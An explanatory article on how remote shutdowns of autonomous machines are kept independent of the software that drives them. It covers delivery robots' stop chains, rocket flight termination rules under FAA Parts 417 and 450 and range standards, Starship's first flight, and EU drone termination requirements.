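# Independent remote shutdown of autonomous vehicles and robots

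## What is a remote shutdown, and what must it be independent of?

A remote shutdown, or remote stop, is a command sent from outside a machine that ends its motion or flight. Driverless taxis, delivery robots, drones, mining trucks and rockets can all be stopped this way. Software controls these machines, so nobody sits at a brake pedal, and the person who wants to stop one may be in another building. Launch ranges, the sites from which rockets fly, require a stop that works even when the rocket's own guidance has failed. Practice varies more on the ground, where some remote stops cut power to the motors and others rely on the driving computer to act on a message.

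The difference matters because an operator presses the stop button when the machine is doing something wrong, and the software steering it is often the cause. If the stop needs that same software to work correctly, it will fail when the operator needs it.

### From sensing to motion

*A Unified AI, Embedded, Simulation, and Mechanical Design Approach* (Gamar, Abduljalil and colleagues, 2025) describes a 15-kilogram delivery robot, built at a university, whose control system is arranged in the usual way. A laser scanner, a depth camera and a motion sensor feed data to a Raspberry Pi, a cheap general-purpose computer. Software on that computer builds a map, locates the robot, picks a path and turns the path into a speed. It sends the speed down a cable to a much simpler chip, the motor controller, which measures how fast the wheels are turning and adjusts the current to the motors until the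 wheels reach that speed. In a car, the last step operates the steering and brakes. In an aircraft, it operates the propellers or the control surfaces, which are hinged flaps that turn the aircraft.

The planning software decides what the machine does next, from choosing a path to choosing a task. The EU's definitions for automated vehicles, which the French Ministry for Transportation's *Automated road transport systems* (2024) quotes, sort driving by time scale. Choosing a destination is strategic. Choosing a lane or deciding to overtake is tactical and takes seconds. Steering to stay in the lane or braking for a sudden hazard is operational and takes milliseconds. Planning covers the slower decisions, but there is no clear boundary between those and the fast ones.

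Engineers used to write most of this by hand, but some companies now train it. *Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion* describes a learned planner on a Coco Robotics delivery robot that takes images from a single front camera and produces a path, which determines the steering and speed commands. *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Serve Robotics, a larger American operator, has replaced hand-coded navigation rules with one learned model. A remote stop has the same job either way, but nobody can list in advance all the ways a learned planner might go wrong, which is a reason to want a stop that does not depend on predicting them.

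### The stop chain

Woowa Brothers, which runs the Baemin food delivery platform, has more than 20 delivery robots in Seoul's Gangnam district. *Woowa Brothers unveils smarter, faster delivery robot* (Ko, 2026) reports that the newest model weighs a little under 100 kilograms and reaches 15 kilometres per hour. Suppose one rolls into a road with traffic coming, and an operator in another building wants to stop it. The stop chain is everything that has to work for the robot to stop: the person or monitor who decides, the sender, the link, the receiver, the power supply and the part that physically stops the machine. Each of these may share something with the planning software.

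A remote shutdown begins when someone notices a problem. One Woowa operator now oversees more than 20 robots, up from two or three at the start. *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026) explains that the company stopped asking operators to watch every robot and now gives them a task only when a robot needs help. At Serve, the robot often raises the alert itself when it cannot get through or detects an impact, as the company's head of safety explains in *Safety at Serve, from Principle to Practice* (Streeter, 2026). A robot that has wrongly classified the road as clear may not raise an alert, and an operator who does check will probably be looking through the robot's own cameras. The decision to stop can therefore depend on the same sensors and judgement as the software it is meant to check.

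Next comes the sender, meaning the operator's console and the servers behind it. The same developers may have written the console's software and the robot's, and one faulty update could reach both. The control room has troubles of its own. Australia's National Transport Commission, in the NTC's *Remote operation of vehicles with an ADS* (2024), lists power cuts, break-ins, fires, storms and attacks on operators' consoles. (An ADS, or automated driving system, is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task.)

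The stop command typically travels over a mobile network, and the robot may use the same modem to send its position and download new maps. If the planning computer controls that modem and hangs, the robot can't receive the command. A shutdown can also depend on suppliers. In a filing for investors, Serve Robotics says its business depends on third-party components in its robots' software and could be affected by errors caused by "human supervisors, network connectivity or automation."

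A receiver on the robot has to turn the message into an action, and its design affects whether the shutdown still works when the robot's computer fails. The small research car in *AutoRally: An open platform for aggressive autonomous driving* (2018) has three remote stops. A wireless relay disconnects the throttle signal. A remote switch takes control away from the computer and gives it to a person. The third is a software message, which works only while a program on the car is running to read it. If the car's computer freezes, the relay can still cut the throttle signal, but the software message has no effect.

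A remote shutdown's independence depends partly on its power supply, which is easy to overlook. The robot that Gamar and colleagues built has two batteries, one for the motors and one for the planning computer, the motor controller and the sensors. This split works well for keeping electrical noise from the motors away from the electronics, but it is wrong for a stop because the planning computer and the chip that should halt the motors share a battery. If that battery fails, both lose power, and what the wheels do next depends on how the motor drivers behave without a signal.

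The last part of a remote shutdown is the one that stops the wheels. Gamar and colleagues put relays in the motor power line to act as a kill switch, which either software or external hardware can control. Hardware control is much more useful if the software is the problem. The head of Woowa's robotics laboratory told Jeon (2026), in *Robot delivery to go mainstream in two to three years*, that the company's new robot uses its motors to hold still and applies the mechanical brake only when it needs to. The old brake engaged with a clunk that could startle pedestrians, but until the new robot's brake engages, standing still depends on powered motors and the electronics that run them. None of the AutoRally car's three stops disconnects power from the motors, and its designers say that a system to do it would not fit the car's size, cost and power budget.

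Some shared dependencies don't belong to any single link. In 2026 several Coco robots bunched up on a Chicago pavement after what the company called a deployment error, which made them all reroute at once as they left their station, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). That incident was only a nuisance, but a similar error that sent 20 robots into traffic would leave one operator with 20 machines to stop in the same few seconds. Coco Robotics is also developing ways for its driving models to learn from each operator intervention, so that the robots anticipate what the operator wants. This should improve their driving, but if the training data included stop commands, the planner would be training on the signal meant to override it.

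### Independence, redundancy and segregation

A remote stop is independent when no failure or action of the planning software can prevent it from working. The definition includes actions because a planner can defeat a stop while working as designed, for instance by choosing a route through an underpass where the radio does not reach. This independence is one-way, because the stop's purpose is to interfere with the planner.

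Redundancy means having more than one device for the same job. It protects against a part that wears out or breaks, but does little against a flaw that every copy contains. On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a Waymo driverless car hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. A few minutes later, another Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) explains that the software had mispredicted how the towed vehicle would move, and that the company updated its entire fleet to fix this. A backup computer in either car, running the same software on the same pictures, would very likely have made the same mistake. For this reason, nuclear engineers add diversity, which the European Nuclear Society's glossary entry *Diversity* defines as building safety devices on physically or technically different principles.

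A common-cause failure is one event that disables both the planning software and the stop meant to guard against it. A flat battery, a bad update, or water in a shared enclosure can do this. Because of such failures, multiplying the two failure rates together can underestimate the chance that both systems fail at once.

Segregation is the physical, electrical and software separation of the stop from other systems. People often use the word to mean independence, and official usage does little to clarify the difference. The World Nuclear Association's paper on instrumentation and control, *Safety Classification for I&C Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*, warns that regulators often define such concepts vaguely or inconsistently. Its own list puts "functional independence" under separation, alongside physical separation and electrical isolation.

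A stop can be segregated from the planning software without being independent of it. If the delivery robot's stop has its own battery, radio and relay, an inspector can open the lid and confirm that the wiring is separate, but the planner can still drive the robot out of range of the stop signal. The inspection is evidence of independence, but showing independence also requires an argument covering everything the planning software might do.

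### Stopping, advising and driving from a distance

Remote operators do several things from the same workstation, and only some of them are stops. In remote driving, a person elsewhere does part or all of the driving, for example by steering and braking from a console. In remote assistance, the automated system keeps driving and a person helps it past a situation it cannot handle, for example by plotting a path around an obstacle or approving a route the system has proposed. Both definitions follow the NTC, which treats remote monitoring as a separate activity.

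Remote assistance is easily mistaken for a remote stop. French rules allow an operator to instruct an automated vehicle to interrupt a manoeuvre, but the French Ministry for Transportation distinguishes giving an instruction from "pure command". The driving system takes the instruction into account, carries it out while keeping people safe, and remains responsible for the manoeuvre. This is sensible when the system is working, since it may have detected a cyclist behind the vehicle whom the operator may not have seen. But if the system has failed, the operator can't rely on an instruction to stop the vehicle, because the failed system has to carry it out.

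A machine can also stop on its own. In road-vehicle law, the planned version of this is called a minimal risk manoeuvre. The driving system looks for the safest place it can reach and stops there. An operator can sometimes request this manoeuvre remotely, but the planning software still carries out the stop.

### A command that must arrive, or a signal that must not cease

The simplest way to signal a stop is to send a "stop" message, but the robot may not receive it. *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (2024) describes a case from early testing in which a robot went out of range just before the stop command arrived. The motor controller kept carrying out the last message it had received, which was an order to move. No software fix could help at that point because the robot was no longer communicating. The team added a watchdog to the motor board, a timer that halts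 the motors when messages cease. They also had operators hold down a button for as long as they wanted the robot to move, so that letting go stopped it.

These remedies belong to the other basic design, stop on loss of signal. The sender regularly transmits a "keep going" signal, and the machine stops if it fails to arrive. *Athena* (Fabian, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for a 50-kilogram tracked rescue robot. A handheld sender transmits about 20 times a second over two kinds of short-range radio and about 9 times a second over a slower kind. If nothing arrives on any of them for 300 milliseconds, the stop engages and a separate circuit board cuts power to the motors. The researchers switched the stop on and off a thousand times in each of five settings. In clear line of sight, the signal took 8 milliseconds on average. The longest delay in any setting was 268 milliseconds,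 with only the slower radio in use. The researchers timed the release of the stop, so these figures measure the radio delay and exclude the 300-millisecond wait.

During that 300-millisecond wait, a robot moving at 15 kilometres per hour covers about 1.25 metres before it begins to brake. A shorter wait would reduce this distance but cause more false stops, because briefer dips in reception would halt the machine. The Athena sender also reaches only about 20 metres through obstructions, so an operator across the city would have to rely on a network that sometimes drops out.

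The source of the "keep going" signal also matters. On the robot that Gamar and colleagues built, the motor controller stops the wheels if speed commands cease for 200 milliseconds. This protects against a crash of the planning computer. But that computer sends the speed commands, so if it keeps issuing wrong ones at the usual rate, the timer never runs out. For a remote stop, the signal must originate outside the machine, and the planning software must be unable to forge it or replay an old copy.

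### What the machine should be doing once it has stopped

The safe state is the condition that a stop is supposed to produce. For a delivery robot or a car, this usually means standing still with the brakes on, which cutting power to the motors mostly achieves. The exceptions include a car on a level crossing and a robot halfway across a road. A multirotor drone falls if its power is cut, so its safe state may be a controlled landing, or a fall onto ground where nobody is standing. Flight termination systems on rockets may destroy the vehicle to keep the wreckage away from people.

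*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) points out that a walking humanoid falls over when it loses power, possibly onto someone, although machinery standards treat an unpowered machine as safe. The humanoid's safe state is to stand and balance, which takes power, sensors and working software. In the paper's test cell, a certified safety controller sends the stop by radio to a Unitree G1 humanoid. A program on the robot's onboard computer receives it and tells the walking software to stand still. The robot also stands still if the link drops. The program that receives the stop runs on the same computer as the balancing software, and that computer has no safety rating.

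The safe state therefore determines how much of the machine must keep running after a stop. On a wheeled robot, a relay can cut off everything upstream of the motors, regardless of what the software was trying to do. On a humanoid, the stop must block the planner, which chooses where to walk, but keep the balance software running, so designers must isolate the balance software from faults in the planner.

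## What do launch ranges require of a destruct command?

A destruct command is the remote stop for a rocket. It ends the thrust so that the rocket comes down, whole or in pieces, where there are no people. The command must be independent of the rocket's guidance, which is its planning software.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, published one of the fullest descriptions of such a stop chain in Part 417 of its regulations, which covered the chain part by part. Part 417 ceased to apply in March 2026. The rules that replaced it specify the required results and give operators more choice of equipment, but US military and NASA ranges still require most of what Part 417 contained.

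### From the switch to the charge

Before a launch, the safety team works out limits that a malfunctioning rocket must not cross. During the flight, a safety officer watches tracking data and operates a switch if the rocket crosses a limit. The equipment from that switch to the transmitting antenna is the command control system. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Command control system requirements* (2008) counted the power supply and air conditioning as parts of this system, since a transmitter that loses power or overheats might not send the command.

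Part 417 required two independent transmitters. If the first showed signs of trouble, such as low power, a drifting frequency or lost contact with the control centre, the second had to take over automatically. The switch had to be quick, because a long gap in the range's radio signal would let an unauthorised transmitter capture the rocket's receiver.

A failing rocket may tumble or swerve, so the antennas had to deliver at least two signals whichever way it pointed. The beam had to be wide enough for the whole command to arrive before the rocket could fly out of it. The receiver had to work with a signal 12 decibels below the normal level, about a sixteenth of the power, and engineers had to show a margin of 6 decibels, a factor of four, in the worst conditions. *Flight safety system analysis* (2011), in the Code of Federal Regulations, required their calculations to include the rocket's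 exhaust plume, which weakens radio signals.

The flight termination system is the onboard part of the chain. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix D to Part 417* (2008) required its radio equipment to be on or above the last stage that could reach a populated area, so that the receiver would not drop away with a spent stage while the rest of the rocket was still dangerous. The receiver had to process an "arm" command before it would accept a "destruct" command. On a liquid-fuelled rocket, the officer also had to be able to shut down the engines first, without destroying anything.

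The receiver's output then goes directly to the arming devices, bypassing the guidance computer, under the Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), which the US test ranges wrote together. An arming device holds a mechanical barrier in front of the explosive or breaks the firing circuit, so that a stray current on the launch pad can't set off the charges. Part 417 required crews to arm the destruct system before the circuits that ignite the engines. On rockets that ignite their engines once already moving, such as those dropped from an aircraft, an interlock had to enforce that order.

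Nobody can turn off a burning solid-fuel motor, so a destruct charge splits its casing, which drops the pressure and ends the thrust. On a liquid-fuelled rocket, the charges usually rupture the tanks and scatter the propellant. In both cases the system must not detonate the propellant. A stage that tears loose may no longer have a working receiver, so Part 417 required any dangerous stage without a complete command system to carry a device that senses the separation and fires the stage's own charges. The battery for those charges had to be on the same stage.

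### What the reliability figure covers

Part 417 required a predicted reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence for both the ground equipment and the onboard equipment. This means engineers must be 95% confident that each set would work at least 999 times in 1,000. The Range Commanders Council points out that their best estimate has to be higher than 0.999, because the lower end of the uncertainty range has to reach that figure. If both sets only just met the requirement and failed independently of each other, the whole system would work about 998 times in 1,000. These figures don't cover whether the officer decides to operate the switch in time.

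The 0.999 reliability figure is a prediction, because demonstrating it by trial would take far more firings than a rocket programme could afford. Engineers calculate it from the reliability of the components and an analysis of how they might fail. The ranges normally treat the requirement as met if a system follows their standard's design rules and passes its tests.

The Code of Federal Regulations also required the probability that the ground equipment would transmit an unwanted command during a flight to be below 1 in 10 million. The allowed probability of failing to terminate was 10,000 times higher, although that limit applied only when a rocket had already gone wrong, while the limit on unwanted commands applied to every launch. Making termination more reliable conflicts with preventing accidental termination, because each extra path that can fire the charges can also fire them by mistake.

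No single failure was allowed to block termination, or to trigger it wrongly and endanger the public. The standard's second limit is similar, but it lets an operator formally accept a single failure that would destroy the rocket without hurting anyone. Avoiding single failures generally means installing two of every component except passive ones such as antennas. A single explosive charge is also allowed if two separate initiators, one at each end, can set it off.

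A single fire could disable two receivers on the same bracket. Part 417 therefore required structural, electrical and mechanical separation between redundant parts. The Range Commanders Council adds that the two units should be as far apart as possible, for example on opposite sides of the rocket, and should face in different directions where feasible. Each has its own battery, cables and connectors.

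The rules for *Flight safety system analysis* required an argument that components and their backups were independent. Engineers had to look for any single cause, including software faults and human error, that could disable a component and its backup together. They had to consider the effects of a short circuit caused by one bent connector pin. They also had to show that destroying one stage would not cut the wires to another before the second stage's charges had received the destruct signal.

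The same analysis had to cover any other system on the rocket that could disarm the termination system, a step engineers call safing. Rockets need safing because live charges are a hazard once the flight no longer requires them, and on some rockets the guidance computer sends the command. A guidance fault could then disarm the system meant to deal with such faults, even if the guidance and termination systems have separate batteries, radios and wiring. The Range Commanders Council holds the guidance computer's safing code to the same software requirements as the termination system, which makes an error less likely but doesn't remove the connection between the two systems.

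### Which rules apply in late 2026

According to the FAA's *Legacy Regulations*, Part 417 was removed from the federal code on 10 March 2026, and licences issued under the old rules had expired by 9 March. Commercial launches now come under Part 450, which had run alongside the older rules for five years. Under Part 450, how reliable the destruct command must be depends on how much harm the rocket could do without it.

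The measure is conditional expected casualties, the average number of people killed or seriously injured if a particular failure happens. A value of 0.01 means one casualty, on average, for every 100 such failures. The operator calculates this for each reasonably foreseeable failure in each significant period of flight, counting people in areas it does not control. The thresholds below come from the FAA's *Agency Advisory Circular* (2025), the draft of AC 450.143-1 that the agency published for comment in May 2025.

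| Conditional expected casualties for the worst failure | Flight safety system | Reliability at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0.01 | Highly reliable (section 450.145) | 0.999 |
| Between 0.001 and 0.01 | Reduced reliability (section 450.143) | 0.900 under the draft circular |
| 0.001 or less | None required | None |

The strictest requirement in Part 417 therefore still applies to the most dangerous flights, and is relaxed only for rockets that would threaten fewer people. A reliability of 0.900 allows the stop to fail one time in ten. If a rocket's failure would cause 0.01 casualties on average without a stop, a stop with that reliability reduces the expected harm to 0.001 casualties, the level at which Part 450 requires no stop at all. This calculation leaves out harm from the debris of a rocket that the system does destroy, which has a separate limit. The operator must also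 keep the total risk to the public below one expected casualty in 10,000 flights.

The FAA's draft would accept less testing for a reduced-reliability system. An operator would typically need to test one to three units, each through at least 16 cycles of heat and cold, compared with the 24 that the ranges' standard requires. The draft is also more flexible about what termination equipment must survive. On a liquid-fuelled rocket, the equipment may not need to survive the vehicle's break-up, because the rocket has usually stopped being a threat by then. Solid-fuel motors often stay intact and keep burning, so their equipment must survive. If a system could not survive the conditions in which it would have to act, the operator would have to count its reliability as zero.

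Independence is the one requirement that the draft barely relaxes. An operator may share hardware between the termination system and the rest of the rocket, but must first verify that no common cause, single failure or pair of failures would make both fail together. The FAA would have to approve how the operator dealt with any fault in the shared hardware. This is a sensible way to relax a rule on segregation, because operators no longer need separate hardware but must still justify their claim that the systems are independent. The underlying law, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety-critical system design, test, and documentation*, is much shorter and requires a design in which no credible fault can raise the risk to the public above its normal level.

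These rules may soon change again. On 9 November 2026 the FAA published three proposals, with comments due by 9 December, according to Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026). One would let operators stop relying on flight abort during one phase of flight and resume it for a later one. At present they can stop only when they will not need it for the rest of the flight. If operators did this by disarming the hardware, they would need a way to rearm it in flight, and a fault in that mechanism could leave the system off when it should be on. Another proposal would settle how to calculate expected casualties when setting flight limits, which applicants have been doing in different ways. The third concerns spacecraft that fall back from orbit uncontrolled, where flight abort does not apply. A larger overhaul is due in 2027, according to the US Department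 of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Supercharges American Dominance in Commercial Space*.

### What the ranges add

The FAA's rules cover commercial launches. Military and NASA ranges apply the Range Commanders Council's Standard 319-25 (June 2025) to any vehicle, including missiles and drones, that their safety offices decide needs a termination system. The standard's main requirements are similar to those in Part 417, but it also covers who controls the stop, how fast it must work and what its software must withstand.

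The range's own safety staff control the termination system, and the organisation flying the rocket may not activate it without their approval. The person who decides to end a flight therefore doesn't work for the organisation that wants it to succeed. By contrast, the delivery robot companies described earlier employ the operators who watch their robots. The range also has final authority over the design. Launch operators can negotiate a version of the standard that suits their vehicle, but a range that took no part in the negotiation can reinstate the original requirements.

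Most ranges accept a delay of up to 250 milliseconds between the command and the termination action. A rocket travelling at 2 kilometres per second covers 500 metres in that time. The safety team must add the delays in tracking, ground equipment and the officer's reactions, then set the flight limits far enough from populated areas to allow for all of them. A slower system is still usable, but the officer must destroy the rocket after a smaller deviation from its planned path.

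Software designers must assume that hardware faults will corrupt programs. They must consider what happens if a single bit in memory flips, the processor jumps to the wrong instruction, the voltage sags or another system sends a flood of random data. No single software failure may disable both redundant halves, and the software may contain no undocumented features. People outside the development team must verify it before production begins and again after every change. The more general rule in Part 450, explained in the FAA's *Computing System Safety* (2021), requires operators to identify each computing item that affects safety and set requirements according to how critical it is.

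### Moving the decision on board

An autonomous flight termination system on board the rocket decides whether to end the flight, instead of a safety officer. SpaceX first relied on one for a Falcon 9 launch in February 2017. The system gets the rocket's position and speed from satellite navigation, inertial sensors (which measure acceleration and rotation), or both. It repeatedly calculates where the rocket would come down if its thrust ended at that moment. If that point crosses a boundary set for the flight, or the rocket breaks another flight rule, the system fires the charges.

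The safety team writes those rules before launch and loads them as a data file, called the mission data load. Because the file is separate from the program, the same program works for many missions. The team can then test the assembled rocket by feeding it data from a simulated flight, for instance through caps fitted over its satellite navigation antennas, and checking that the unit triggers when it should.

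An autonomous unit can stop a rocket without a ground transmitter, a radio link or a quick human reaction, but it depends on navigation data. An officer with radar can still see a rocket whose own navigation has failed, whereas an autonomous unit without good data can't apply its rules, so its designers have to decide in advance what it should do. For this reason, the Range Commanders Council extends its survival requirements to the tracking equipment that an autonomous system uses.

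Rockets carry two units so that the flight is still protected if one fails. The second unit doesn't help if both have the same wrong line in the data file or share a programming error. Independent software checks and rehearsals with simulated flights have to catch these errors. The FAA's draft circular for reduced-reliability systems does not cover this software, so an operator who fits a cheaper autonomous unit still has to justify its software another way.

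Engineers keep the termination software separate from guidance because guidance errors are among the main faults it has to catch. They also have to verify the termination software again whenever it changes. If it shared a program with guidance, every improvement to the steering could reopen the safety case, whereas a small separate program can stay the same for years.

This is probably the best existing example of an on-board stop that does not rely on the planning software. It works partly because it only has to check a position and a speed against limits that people set in advance, and does not have to determine why the rocket has gone off course. Such limits would not be enough for a delivery robot, which can be exactly where it should be and still be about to hit someone.

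### Starship's first flight

On 20 April 2023 SpaceX launched its Starship rocket and Super Heavy booster together for the first time. According to the account SpaceX published that September, leaking propellant caught fire at the base of the booster and cut the connection to the main flight computer. Most of the engines lost communication and the rocket went out of control. After the rocket left its expected path and began to tumble, the autonomous system issued a destruct command, and all the detonators fired as expected. SpaceX said the rocket broke up after an "unexpected delay", about 237 seconds after engine ignition. The account did not give the length of the delay, but the company's chief executive, Elon Musk, had earlier put it at about 40 seconds.

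On this account, the termination system worked independently of the computer flying the rocket, detecting the problem and setting off its charges even though the fire had disabled that computer. But the explosion did not open the tanks enough to destroy the vehicle. A 250-millisecond limit on the termination action would not necessarily have exposed this weakness, since the charges can fire on time and still leave the rocket in one piece. Someone also has to show by analysis or test that the charges will break up that particular vehicle. SpaceX strengthened and requalified the system before the next flight, and the FAA's list of 63 corrective actions included further analysis and testing of it.

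### Why crewed aircraft have none

Airliners and other crewed aircraft carry no destruct system. Range safety protects people on the ground by destroying the vehicle, which makes sense when no one is aboard. On an airliner, a destruct command would kill everyone on it, even if a false alarm triggered the command. Aviation regulators instead require designs in which catastrophic failures are extremely improbable, and rely on pilots to land the aircraft when something breaks.

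The requirements for crewed spaceflight are less clear-cut. The Space Shuttle had destruct charges on its solid-fuel boosters, and a safety officer used them in 1986 after Challenger broke apart and both boosters flew on. For vehicles with a crew, the Range Commanders Council requires the powered part to meet the full standard but decides case by case when the crew's compartment is an integral part of the vehicle. If the crew needs time to escape, the range builds into its ground equipment a delay between shutting down the engines and firing the charges. The FAA's draft circular does not apply to crewed vehicles whose operators must show that a dangerous failure is extremely remote.

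The ranges also fly old military aircraft without pilots, as targets for weapons tests. Once converted, these aircraft must have a termination system, even if they had none when pilots flew them. At least one termination path must be independent of the ordinary control link, and that link must not be able to override it. Activating the system must leave the aircraft unable to glide, so that it comes down inside the area the range has cleared.

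## What do drone rules require, and how much independence is enough?

For certain flights, EU drone rules require the remote pilot to have a means of ending the flight that is "reliable, predictable and independent from the automatic flight control and guidance system". The way the pilot activates it must also be independent of that system. The stop must force the drone to descend and prevent it from travelling horizontally under power. EASA's *Means of Compliance with Special Condition SC Light UAS Medium Risk 01* (2022), a guide from the EU's aviation safety agency, quotes this requirement and sets out one way to meet it.

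The wording requires the stop to be independent of automatic flight control, not just planning software. Flight control includes the fast loop that adjusts a drone's motors to keep the aircraft level, so the stop has to work even if that loop fails. The wording also covers activation, so a separate motor switch doesn't qualify if the pilot can reach it only through the autopilot.

### Which flights the requirement covers

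Regulation 2019/947 divides drone flights into three categories by risk. Open-category flights use drones under 25 kilograms, stay within the pilot's sight, and need no authorisation. Certified flights are about as risky as crewed aviation and follow similar rules. Flights between these levels belong to the specific category, where the operator must assess the risk and get an authorisation from the national aviation authority. For some common kinds of flight, EASA has done most of the assessment and published it as a template. Templates S-01 and S-02 require an independent stop.

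The S-01 template covers flights within the pilot's sight, including in towns. S-02 covers flights beyond the pilot's sight in sparsely populated areas, with observers watching the airspace. Under both, the operator must keep uninvolved people out of the area below the flight. Each template follows one of the EU's standard scenarios, but EASA's *Easy Access Rules for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2021) explains that the templates also allow drones without the scenario's class label, such as privately built ones.

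Requiring a forced descent is reasonable when the ground below has been cleared of people. *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021), a report by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), notes that a blunt object weighing about 5 kilograms can kill someone after falling 3 metres. Over a crowd, cutting the motors could do more harm than letting a faulty drone fly on. The forced-descent requirement does not apply to open-category flights, and specific-category flights outside these templates usually have to meet a more general rule about staying inside their area.

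EU law also has an unusual definition of autonomy. According to EASA's *Special Condition Light Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2020), an operation is autonomous if the remote pilot cannot intervene. A drone that plans its whole route is therefore arguably not operating autonomously, in the legal sense, as long as someone can still end its flight.

### Keeping a drone inside its area

A drone can fly a long way after its operator loses control of it. In May 2020, an operator in Latvia lost control of a 25-kilogram experimental drone that had enough fuel to fly for 90 hours at about 70 kilometres per hour, the AAIB reports. That gave it a range of about 6,300 kilometres. The authorities closed the airspace around Riga's airport during the search, and the drone was found in a tree 13 days later.

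European authorities assess many specific-category flights with SORA, a method developed by JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. SORA gives each operation a risk level, or SAIL, from I to VI. A diagram in EASA's *Easy Access Rules* shows how SORA also divides the space around the flight. The drone flies its planned route inside the flight geography. A contingency volume surrounds the flight geography, and together they make up the operational volume. Around that is the ground risk buffer, a strip in which the drone may crash. The drone must not reach the adjacent areas beyond the buffer.

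If the drone strays into the contingency volume, the pilot or the autopilot tries to bring it back. Termination is the last resort. In its replies to a public consultation, EASA said emergency procedures should trigger termination when the drone reaches the outer edge of the operational volume, so that the wreckage lands in the buffer.

The general rule, Light-UAS.2511, is that no probable failure may take the drone outside the operational volume. The rule is stricter if adjacent areas are much riskier, for instance if a town borders the field where the drone is flying. Then no single failure may take the drone beyond the buffer, and the operator must show that the probability of an escape is acceptable. Any software whose errors could lead directly to an escape must also follow a development standard that EASA accepts. SORA 2.0 called these two tiers basic and enhanced containment. The current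 version, SORA 2.5, has low, medium and high levels instead, and requires more for larger drones and more populated surroundings.

### EASA's checklist for a segregated stop

EASA's guide (MOC Light-UAS.2511-01) describes a simple way to meet the stricter rule. An operator can fit a separate termination system, go through a design checklist, run some tests and declare the result to the national authority. The guide applies up to SAIL II and mainly to drones no more than 3 metres across.

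Most of the checklist concerns segregating the stop from the drone's normal control system. The ground unit that triggers the stop should keep working if the pilot's control unit fails or malfunctions. The stop should have its own receiver on the drone, and its radio link should use a different frequency band from the control link. An automatic stop should get the drone's position from equipment that the autopilot does not use in normal flight.

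The guide allows the stop to share some resources with the drone's other systems. The stop may run on the drone's main power supply, because a drone that loses power will usually crash inside its area anyway. However, a supply that delivers the wrong voltage might disable the stop while the motors keep turning, so the operator has to rule this out. The stop and the autopilot may both use satellite navigation if each has its own receiver, although jamming could then mislead both. They may also both use mobile networks, and EASA recommends, but does not require, different providers.

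The tests begin on a workbench, with at least 10 activations of the system before it is installed. The second stage requires at least 10 more with the system fitted to the drone on the ground, at the maximum operating distance if a person triggers the stop. The third stage requires at least 20 activations in flight, at the lowest and highest operating heights and in different directions relative to the antenna. In flight, the drone may record the stop signal instead of cutting its motors. If any activation fails, the operator must find and record the cause, then restart the tests from the workbench stage.

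EASA treats a system that passes as having less than a 1-in-100 chance of failing per flight hour, while launch ranges require 1 in 1,000 from the equipment on a rocket. Forty successes in a row show with 95% confidence only that the stop fails less than about 7% of the time, which doesn't meet even EASA's figure. However, the guide also requires as many end-to-end activations as the stop will perform in its whole life, including routine checks. For a stop that someone checks on 260 working days, that brings the total to 300, which would be just enough to show a failure rate below 1 in 100.

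### What the arithmetic assumes

EASA uses this figure to estimate how often a drone would escape beyond the buffer. At SAIL II, it assumes less than one loss of control per 100 flight hours, and that the drone leaves its operational volume in at most one in ten of these cases. The stop then fails at most once in 100 attempts. Multiplying the three numbers gives less than one escape per 100,000 flight hours.

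The one-in-ten assumption suits drones that fall when something breaks. After a planning error, the drone may remain stable and fly to the wrong place, so it is likely to leave its area much more than one time in ten.

The multiplication also leaves out common-cause failures. Suppose that one in 20 of the failures that would let a drone escape also disables the stop. The chance that the stop fails then rises from 1% to about 6%, and drones escape about six times as often as estimated. Making the stop ten times more reliable would reduce its chance of failure only to about 5%. For small drones, removing shared causes can therefore prevent many more escapes than buying better components.

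The 1-in-100 figure is also a rate per flight hour, but the calculation needs the chance that the stop has already failed when someone tries to use it. The guide requires a check before the first flight of the day at each site. If the drone then flies for five hours, a stop that fails at the permitted rate has about a 5% chance of having failed by the end of the day. To address this, the checklist calls for a way for the pilot to detect that the stop has become unavailable.

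Termination also takes time, so the guide tells operators how wide to make the buffer. By default, they allow 3 seconds for the person and the equipment to react, then add the horizontal distance the drone travels as it comes down. A multirotor travelling at 15 metres per second covers 45 metres in those 3 seconds. If it then falls from a height of 120 metres, it travels up to another 74 metres horizontally, so it needs a buffer of about 120 metres in still air.

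A parachute softens the impact but can make the buffer much wider. In a wind of 8 metres per second, a drone descending from the same height at 5 metres per second would drift about 190 metres, and the guide adds another 10%. S-01 and S-02 still call for some way to soften the impact. One reason is that a pilot who expects to wreck an expensive drone may hesitate to stop it.

EASA limited the guide to SAIL II partly because it expected to examine designs for riskier flights itself. The trade site EU Drone Port says operators now need EASA's design verification only at SAIL IV, and national authorities may accept operators' declarations below that level.

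### Segregation or no single failure?

EASA's original proposal called for an "independent FTS" (flight termination system). Several companies and trade associations asked whether "independent" meant a separate plug-in unit or a design in which no single failure could both send the drone astray and block the stop, even if the stop and the autopilot shared parts. They wanted EASA to accept either. EASA removed the phrase but kept the segregation requirements. It agreed that an analysis showing no such single failure could satisfy Light-UAS.2511, but not under this guide, which was meant for designs simple enough for an operator to declare.

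In an example from the drone makers Azur Drones and Skydio, the pilot moves the control sticks in a particular combination to send a command over the ordinary control link that brakes the rotors. This fails the segregation test because the stop and the controls share a receiver, but it might pass a no-single-failure analysis if the drone reliably came down by itself whenever the control link failed.

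The analysis can be more thorough than a segregation checklist, since engineers have to ask what happens when each part fails and may find a shared connector that the checklist does not mention. But it covers only the failures they list, and programming errors are hard to list. Light-UAS.2511 covers those errors separately, by requiring a development standard. EASA treats a segregated stop as meeting that requirement too, so the autopilot's software has to follow a development standard only if the stop relies on it.

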